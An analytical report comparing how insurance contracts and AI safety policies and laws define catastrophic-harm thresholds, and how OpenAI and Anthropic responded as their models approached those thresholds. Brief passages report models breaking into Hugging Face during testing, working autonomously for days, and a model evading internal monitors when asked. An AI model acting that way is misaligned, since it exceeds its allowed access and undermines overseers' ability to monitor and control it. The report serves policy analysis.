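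The H1N1 virus proved milder than many people had feared, and governments ended up with vaccine they didn't need. Critics noticed that in May 2009 WHO had removed a passage from its website that described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. Some WHO advisers also had ties to drug companies, and WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members secret until the pandemic was over.

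A committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, reviewed WHO's decisions and reported in 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised WHO for lacking a good measure of severity and for poor procedures on conflicts of interest. Secrecy had made an honest decision look suspicious, and the review came too late to change many minds.

Much of the trouble with WHO's pandemic phases came from governments' purchase contracts. WHO had designed the phases to track the spread of a virus, but governments used them to trigger purchases that should have depended on severity as well. A severity condition would have avoided some of the waste but delayed the orders, since nobody knows how deadly a new virus is in its first weeks. WHO's 2013 guidance separated its global phases from the actions that individual countries should take.

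### Which safeguards worked

Naming a data source was the most effective way to settle disputes. Because the Mariah Re contracts named one, a judge could dismiss the case without a trial. The World Trade Center binders left a key word undefined, so the courts had to reconstruct dozens of negotiations. Naming a source gives less protection against error, and a badly chosen source can cause problems, as happened when governments tied vaccine orders to WHO's pandemic phases.

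Contracts also differ in who holds the money during a dispute.

| Dispute | Amount at issue | Who held the money | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center | Up to $3.5 billion extra | The insurers | 2007, over five years after the attack |
| Covéa | £69.3 million of losses | The reinsurer | 2024, over four years after the nurseries closed |
| Mariah Re | $100 million | American Family | 2015, about three years after the payout |
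| Rain gauges | About $3 million | The ranchers | 2024, almost seven years after the payouts |

American Family's contract let it withdraw the money at any time once AIR had reported, even if there were objections. Paying before a dispute is settled suits an honest sponsor, who needs the money soon after a storm, and removes the other side's incentive to prolong the dispute. It also suited the ranchers, because the government had to recover payments it had already made. This approach works best when the recipient can't tamper with the measurement and could return the money if it lost.

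Independent review worked when the reviewer had the power to end the dispute. The reinsurers disliked Foxton's ruling, but the courts' final decision bound them. The Fineberg committee and the Famine Review Committee could only try to persuade, and they struggled most to convince people who already distrusted the agency involved. Publishing the reviewers' names and data beforehand would help more than defending them later.

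Backup instruments exposed the rain gauge fraud. Each square had four or more stations, so the ranchers had to tamper with gauges across a wide area, which made the damage much harder to mistake for ordinary wear. Observations of storm clouds contradicted the gauges, and the pattern of insurance claims suggested a motive. But nobody put this evidence together in time to stop the payments. The insurers could have compared the gauges with existing radar data before paying. Weather officials considered building a fence around the Springfield gauge, but it would have protected only that gauge.

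## The harm thresholds written into AI safety policies and laws

The World Trade Center dispute lasted more than five years largely because the temporary insurance contracts did not define "occurrence". AI companies and legislators differ widely in how carefully they define "catastrophic". Some specify a number of deaths and a sum of money, while others leave the word undefined.

### What counts as a catastrophe

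OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets much higher harm thresholds than its *Frontier Governance Framework*. When it published the latter in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI set the higher thresholds so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and notes that its other safety measures cover many smaller harms. Those thresholds may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023.

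Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer gives a figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, to mean the worst harms AI might cause, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A footnote about new chemical and biological weapons comes closest to a measurement, setting the scale at events at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic uses separate compliance documents to address the numerical thresholds in laws such as California's.

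Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term "severe harm" throughout but gives no figure for it, even in a three-page glossary. Google also has a lower set of capability levels for harm that is "significant but not severe", so it has to separate two levels of harm without a numerical scale.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is the most specific of the laws. The text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the following January. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind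 in the United States.

SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at "mass casualties", which it did not define, or $500 million of damage. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. Amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December brought it closer to California's law. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its possible effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, without giving a figure. The EU's code of practice leaves companies to set their own criteria for how much of that risk is acceptable.

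| Text | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Systemic risk | More than 50 dead | $1 billion |
| Anthropic's policy | Catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure |
| Google's framework | Severe harm | No figure | No figure |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
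| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" | $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Critical harm | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure |

Past disasters show how far apart these thresholds are. Judged only by size, Hurricane Melissa's $8.8 billion of damage in Jamaica is almost nine times California's threshold, but it would have to be more than 20 times larger to reach $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. The death toll from the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka was about five times California's threshold but far short of thousands.

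The thresholds also differ in how much financial loss they equate with harm to one person. California treats harm to 50 people and a loss of $1 billion as equally serious, which is $20 million a person. The lowest readings of the *Preparedness Framework*'s thresholds are 2,000 people and $200 billion, or $100 million a person. OpenAI and the legislators may not have intended to set an exchange rate. But a company that set its priorities by the *Preparedness Framework* would have relatively less reason to worry about attacks that cause only financial losses than one that used California's thresholds.

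OpenAI's summary of the law in its *Frontier Governance Framework* is also slightly inaccurate, because it counts only "fatalities", whereas California counts serious injuries as well. A chemical attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 100 would exceed the law's number but not OpenAI's. This may not matter much in practice, because OpenAI gives the 50 deaths as an example of the risks it covers, not a limit on them.

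### How 100 deaths became 50

SB 53 had a higher casualty threshold for most of its passage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes a threshold of more than 100 people dead or seriously injured. The threshold was 50 by the time the committee analysed the bill again in September. Amendments had been published late the week before, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

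Nobody seems to have explained the change publicly. Halving the number makes the law look tougher, but the other changes to the definition mostly favoured developers.

| | Bill in July 2025 | Law signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People dead or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
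| Cyberattacks | The model carries out or assists an attack | The model attacks without meaningful human intervention |

Suppose a gang uses an AI model to steal $10 million from each of 150 banks over a year. The thefts total $1.5 billion, and under the July wording they would probably have counted as one scheme. Under the final wording, a company could argue that they were 150 incidents, each far below $1 billion. The law also probably doesn't cover the attack if the gang planned each theft and used the model as an assistant, though the July bill would have.

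These two amendments may well have removed more cases from the definition than the lower number added. Legislators may have traded one for the other, though there is no direct evidence of this.

The final definition has two parts, and a risk has to satisfy both:

(more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, *or* more than $1 billion of damage) *and* the model does one of three listed things

California's law counts deaths and damage only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human intervention; or escapes the control of its developer or user. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these alongside the deaths and damage as though any one item would be enough, which makes the law sound much broader than it is. If an engineer relied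 on a model's faulty calculation and a bridge collapsed, killing 200 people, the death toll would be four times California's threshold, but the collapse wouldn't count because the model would have done none of the three things.

The law treats causes more broadly. A model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm, whereas New York's original bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. If a model raised the chance of a deadly attack from 1% to 5%, it would have contributed a good deal, but on an ordinary reading the attack still wouldn't be probable.

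The difference between a threshold of 50 deaths and one of 100 matters little to a company deciding which risks to study, since nobody can forecast the death toll of a hypothetical attack that precisely. It matters more to employees, because the July bill barred developers from retaliating against staff who reported the company's activities to the authorities with reasonable cause to believe they posed a catastrophic risk. An employee worried about an attack that might kill 70 people would have had a stronger claim to that protection under a threshold of 50.

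The number also matters after a disaster. The July bill required developers to report several kinds of "critical safety incident", including harm from a catastrophic risk that had come to pass. At that point somebody could count the dead and injured, as an insurer counts losses after a storm. Other kinds of incident had far lower thresholds. For example, developers had to report losing control of a model if even one person was hurt.

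The $1 billion threshold is not indexed to inflation. The July bill would have let California's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" every year, but not the harm figures, and the final law fixes them too. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys now, so the dollar threshold will get easier to meet, as FEMA's $1 per resident did, while inflation won't affect the threshold for the number of people harmed.

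The two Californian bills differ even more in what happens when a risk meets the definition than in their figures. SB 1047 would have prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and assessments, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The July version of SB 53 even allowed a company to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk if it published its reasoning. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He then convened a group of experts, whose report shaped SB 53.

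### From a harm to a capability

A company uses its harm threshold to choose which dangers to track, then sets a capability threshold for each of them. OpenAI's process is the easiest to follow. It tracks a capability closely only if the resulting harm meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way for AI to cause it.
- **Measurable:** tests can track the capability behind it.
- **Severe:** it could reach thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.
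- **Net new:** people could not already cause it with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** it takes effect at once, or nobody can stop it once it has begun.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its list of five criteria. Only one of the criteria includes the harm figure, so a danger can be enormous and still fail the others. Nuclear weapons, for example, could kill far more than thousands of people, but OpenAI places nuclear and radiological threats in a lower group that it researches without setting thresholds. This is probably because the risk is hard to measure, since OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information.

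The last criterion leaves out harms that build up gradually and could still be reversed, much as reinsurers had hoped the word "catastrophe" would exclude slow losses.

Once OpenAI has chosen a danger, it describes how the harm might happen, identifies what abilities a model would need, and from then on tests for those abilities. It uses the harm figure again, at least in principle, when it judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But it has not defined "sufficiently" as a probability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from 2025, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

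OpenAI's two harm thresholds allow a rough check of how much the number affects the capabilities a company looks for. The *Preparedness Framework* requires at least 40 times as many victims as the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and at least 200 times as much damage. Yet the two documents' capability thresholds are nearly identical. The *Frontier Governance Framework*'s middle tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s High threshold almost word for word, and its top tier for cyberattacks does the same with the Critical threshold. By contrast, moving a catastrophe bond's attachment point by a factor of 200 would greatly change the chance of a payout.

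This has a good explanation in biology, where a novice with a dangerous pathogen might kill 60 people or 60,000, so a company worried about either outcome would look for the same ability. The explanation is weaker for cyberattacks, because a model could probably help cause $1 billion of damage well before it could help cause $200 billion. OpenAI said the second document applied relevant parts of its existing approach, so it may have carried over the old capability thresholds without reworking them for the lower figure.

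Google also works backwards from harm. It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each "critical capability level" at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to lead to harm in one of those ways. A model reaches the level for weapons if it can give people with low to medium resources help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

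"Expected" harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If *s* is the number of deaths in an attack, *p*₀ its yearly probability without the model and *p*₁ its probability with the model, then

additional expected harm = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *s*

If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, expected deaths rise by 20 a year. Google's wording doesn't specify whether "severe scale" applies to the 10,000 deaths or the 20. An attack that kills 10,000 people is certainly severe, but many ordinary products cause 20 deaths a year. Google's formula is closer to a risk threshold than any other company's because it includes both probability and size, but it doesn't make the hardest choice, which is what figures to set for them.

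Anthropic avoids numbers for harm but uses several for capability. It will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second test requires, among other things, that one year bring as much progress as two years would have brought before. If progress had been equivalent to a ninefold increase in training each year, doubling the pace would make it equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

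Even with these numbers, the threshold isn't easy to apply. Anthropic revised it in April and July 2026 and acknowledges that it has been difficult to define. One problem was whether the threshold would be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but something else slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

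California legislators defined the harm and left companies to decide which capabilities could cause it. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would require developers to include capability thresholds in their safety documents, disclose when a model exceeded them, and record what they did in response. This is sensible insofar as companies know their models best, but two developers can start from the same threshold of 50 deaths and look for quite different capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. So legislators partly borrowed their method from the companies they were regulating, and added a numerical harm threshold that some of those companies had chosen not to use.

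### Scoring the texts

The table below scores five texts on the five parts of a threshold. "Clear" means an outsider could apply that part without asking the writers what they meant. The scores for quantity and level refer to the definition of harm, not the capability thresholds.

| Text | Quantity | Level | Aggregation rule | Determining party | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Clear | Partial: a rough order of magnitude | Missing | Clear: OpenAI's leadership | Clear at the Critical level: a halt |
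| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Clear | Clear | Partial: "a single incident" | Clear: OpenAI | Partial: no release above "acceptable" risk |
| Anthropic's policy | Partial | Partial: COVID-19, for one danger | Missing | Clear: two named officers | Partial: depends on competitors |
| Google's framework | Partial | Missing | Missing | Partial: "the appropriate governance function" | Partial: no release above "acceptable" risk |
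| California's SB 53 | Clear | Clear | Partial: "a single incident" | Partial: mostly the developer | Clear: publish and report |

The five texts are weakest on aggregation. None explains how to group harms, and three don't mention it. Aggregation has caused some of the most expensive disputes in insurance.

The companies are more likely to name a decision-maker than to name an independent one. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create the same danger anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a report both covers models that have automated AI research and leaves out important information, although the trust can ask for one at other times. Google does not name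 a person or office to decide, and it accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Unusually, what Anthropic promises to do once a threshold is crossed depends partly on its competitors. Its policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the world might end up less safe. It does commit to delaying its most capable models in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead over every competitor. The payout on Jamaica's catastrophe bond, by contrast, does not depend on whether other issuers are paying.

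The thresholds with the clearest numbers have the mildest consequences. California's law sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but mostly requires companies to produce documents. OpenAI would halt development at its Critical level, but it decides whether a model has reached that level by a "holistic judgment". This makes some sense, because legislators can more easily set a precise threshold when crossing it has little effect on a company, and a company has good reason to want room for judgment when crossing it could stop its most important project. But it also makes the decisions with the most at stake the hardest for outsiders to check.

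### The case for leaving the number out

Forecasts of AI harm are too uncertain to support a precise figure. If two competent analysts can disagree by a factor of ten about how many people an attack would kill, neither can reliably say whether it would kill more than 50, and setting a numerical threshold would be less honest than using a plain word. Anthropic similarly says that AI is developing too quickly for it to specify far in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that in its experience fixed lists of safeguards become too rigid.

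Some of the worst outcomes are also poorly measured by deaths or dollars. If a small group used AI to take over a government without bloodshed, Anthropic's "fundamental destabilization of global systems" would cover it, and the EU's reference to society as a whole might too, but a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would not. Death counts also give poor early warning of harm from AI, as they do for a new disease.

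A harm figure can also make smaller harms look acceptable. OpenAI evidently saw this danger, since it attached a reminder about smaller harms to its definition. If the figure can change by a factor of 200 without changing OpenAI's capability thresholds, a company may lose little by leaving it out.

The main argument for including a number in a harm threshold is that it gives outsiders a basis for challenging a company's conclusions. If Google concludes that a model could not cause severe harm, an outside expert who expects 500 deaths cannot show that Google has broken its own rule, because Google can reply that 500 deaths is not severe. Anthropic concedes part of this point. It acknowledges that parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate, which would require those bodies to have some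 shared idea of what they were assessing.

Numbers also make changes easy to see, as when California's threshold fell from 100 to 50 in the summer of 2025. If a company gradually came to use "severe" only for larger harms, there might be no document that showed the change. The people deciding what counts as severe might not notice it either, particularly if each new model came a little closer to what the word used to mean.

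These arguments apply most strongly to laws. An employee deciding whether to report a danger, or a company deciding whether an accident is reportable, needs to know what the legal definition covers, and a court may have to settle it afterwards. In a company's own policy, where the harm figure mostly helps the company choose which dangers to track, an order of magnitude would probably be enough. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 shows that the threshold doesn't have to be a number. A well-known event gives outsiders something specific to challenge, without implying that anyone can distinguish a risk of 50 deaths from a risk of 51. The comparison is still open to dispute, because the pandemic killed millions of people, closed schools and cost trillions of dollars, and Anthropic has not specified which of those consequences a new weapon would have to match.

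## What happened when AI models approached the thresholds

Since May 2025, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have reached, or may have reached, thresholds in the companies' own safety policies. The companies usually acted before they were sure a model had reached a threshold. They also rewrote their policies as the models improved, and critics have disputed what the existing wording required.

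### Acting without proof of a crossing

Anthropic's early policies tied levels of capability to sets of safeguards. The set called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is aimed mainly at people with fairly modest resources who want help making chemical or biological weapons. It includes programs called classifiers, which check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It also includes stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) says it first used these safeguards in May 2025.

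Anthropic says that some of its models had clearly approached a threshold without definitely passing it, and that it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

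Suppose tests can only place a model's ability within a range. A company that waits for proof acts when the bottom of the range reaches the threshold, while a precautionary company acts when the top does, because it can no longer rule out a crossing. Worse tests widen the range and make the precautionary company act earlier, which gives it a good reason to improve them.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025. The standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. The reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic relaxed part of the standard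 in the same month it began using it.

OpenAI took a similar approach to its High level, the lower of its two thresholds. In June 2025, as its models approached that level in biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards. In December it was assuming that new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

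These decisions are evidence against the worry that a company judging its own models will never find that one has crossed a threshold. By contrast, the US Treasury Secretary, who also has a reason to decline, has never certified a terrorist attack. However, the consequences for the AI companies were manageable. Anthropic described the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable, and neither company had to withhold its models from the market indefinitely.

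### The dispute over "in conjunction with"

A High rating in cybersecurity is supposed to bring several protections, including one against a model that behaves deceptively while the company uses it heavily for its own research. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of failing to provide this protection for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*).

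OpenAI replied that the protection was necessary only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability. The two sides were applying different rules:

- **Critics:** High cyber ability → extra safeguards
- **OpenAI:** High cyber ability *and* long-range autonomy → extra safeguards

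OpenAI's reading is plausible, since "in conjunction with" normally adds a condition. But as with the World Bank's pandemic insurance, an extra condition can delay a response and never speed it up. In this case OpenAI also decided whether its model met the condition, and its critics could not appeal to a court or arbitrator.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach met the Critical level

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test, as the company revealed in July 2026. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and the other was a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. The models had reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the autonomy condition was now clearly met and asked where the safeguards were.

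The breach also raised the possibility that a model had reached the Critical level, where OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two tests for that level. A model has to meet only one of them:

- With no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels".
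- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Johnson told Fortune that a plain reading of the policy would put the models at Critical. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

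Johnson also acknowledged that the breach might not have met the first test if "all severity levels" means that a model must be able to exploit even the most serious kinds of flaw. On that reading, a single incident could hardly ever satisfy the test, particularly since it also requires "many" systems. The critics had a better argument under the second test, which mentions neither severity nor a large number of systems. But that test requires "hardened" targets, and OpenAI had not defined how well protected a target had to be.

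OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the rating, but a spokesperson promised a thorough review and a technical report. In August OpenAI said it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In September it called Astra, which had no part in the breach, the first model it was designating as Critical. OpenAI had therefore not rated the unreleased model that took part in the breach as Critical, and it didn't explain why in either statement.

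### Astra becomes the first Critical model

OpenAI moved quickly once its tests suggested that Astra might be Critical:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Pauses some frontier training for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announces that it can't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and pauses internal work on the model that doesn't meet new security rules |
| August 18 | Promises to revise the *Preparedness Framework*, and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
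| August 28 | Restarts the large training run |
| September 1 | Rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| September 3 | Releases Astra |

The case for the rating began with automated tests. Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because its training data might have included the answers, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this one too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

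OpenAI concluded from this that Astra was Critical, but it didn't specify which of the two tests the model had met or what "all severity levels" meant. Its plain-language summary omitted that phrase and replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which seems slightly easier to satisfy. The dispute from July therefore became much less urgent, but it wasn't resolved.

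It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever carried out the halt. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release. It stopped some training in the summer but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI had already restarted the large run when it formally rated Astra Critical, and it approved the safeguards for release in the same announcement, so the rating itself did not stop anything.

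In OpenAI's defense, it had treated Astra as possibly Critical since August 7, so the precautions came well before the label. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the precautions were very costly and delayed research, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

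But the threshold may not have been the only cause of these measures. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the breach and Astra's abilities, and the two-week pause came after the breach. A serious accident might have led to much the same response without any written policy.

To release Astra, OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 got past this safeguard, though OpenAI had others behind it. Without a numerical standard for "sufficiently", outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were good enough.

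OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Monitoring was one of the safeguards that OpenAI relied on to release the model, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try.

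During these same weeks, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for such assessments. OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Outside tests of Astra

Irregular, an outside tester, found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

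That result is hard to reconcile with the Critical rating, because both of OpenAI's tests require success against hardened systems. Irregular may have used tougher targets, given the model less help, or meant something stricter by "hardened". In any case, OpenAI rated its model more severely than Irregular's results alone would have required. This is some evidence that OpenAI wasn't stretching the definition to avoid the label, although the label had less serious consequences for the company once the safeguards were ready.

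Stronger support for the rating came on December 1 in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had reviewed the network's security and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

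The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which was the right choice for checking a capability threshold. It matters more that nobody was defending the network, when a well-protected company would normally have staff watching for intruders, and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute concluded that the cyber abilities of AI models had advanced rapidly since April.

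GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also fit OpenAI's decision to leave that model at High. They are weaker evidence against the critics, who were also concerned about the more capable unreleased model, which the institute did not test.

These results arrived almost three months after Astra's release, too late to influence it but still useful to others. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

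### The framework OpenAI promised to rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new *Preparedness Framework* by early December 2026. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research to public release. It also brought four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) into the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors should provide better evidence, but OpenAI's leadership still decides under the existing framework.

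OpenAI has also proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share, with each developer having to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing one. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. The proposal does not set the exact level of the thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

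### Anthropic gives up some promises to act alone

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

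Two weeks later Anthropic replaced its whole policy and dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. The new research threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which is roughly equivalent to the level above AI R&D-4 in the old policy. GovAI notes that Anthropic also stopped committing to the detailed explanation.

The timing looks bad, because Anthropic removed a threshold just as it was struggling to show that its models were below it. In its favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the new policy requires regular reports on risk across its models. Anthropic therefore kept much of the disclosure, but a specific finding no longer triggers a specific duty.

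Anthropic had broader reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it found the evidence too ambiguous to make a strong public case. It also thought that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose.

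The largest change was that Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. GovAI points out that the old promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could bring very expensive safeguards or a pause. A footnote in the old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a similar provision.

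GovAI was at first rather negative about the new policy but became more positive. It thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to make a commitment it wouldn't keep, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened its existing safeguards. It still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

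The argument for honesty is persuasive, but it also means that the old promise was a weak trigger. Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to pause. A catastrophe bond would be worth little if investors could cancel it once they learned that a payout would be expensive.

Anthropic also removed references to cyber operations from its policy, without explanation. The old policy had listed them as a capability to assess but never set a formal threshold. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier, easier simulated attack. That summer, according to Axios, Anthropic found that its models had also breached real systems during testing. Companies that write their own policies choose which dangers get thresholds as well as where to set them, and Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that either event could cross.

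### Small changes of wording

Anthropic issued five versions of its new policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) differ on two of the most important thresholds:

| | Version 3.1, April | Version 3.4, July |
|---|---|---|
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people create and use them | The model can replace scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
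| Potential harm from those weapons | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Pace of AI progress | Twice the rate expected without AI's help | Twice that rate, and also twice the fastest sustained rate seen without AI's help |
| Further acceleration | Possible if the trend continues | Likely if the trend continues |

Anthropic changed its weapons threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern", which made it easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. A weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would have fallen short in April but could count in July. A model that made a team of weapons scientists much faster without replacing any rare expertise would no longer count in July, though it might have in April. Whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach overall depends on which of these abilities models acquire first.

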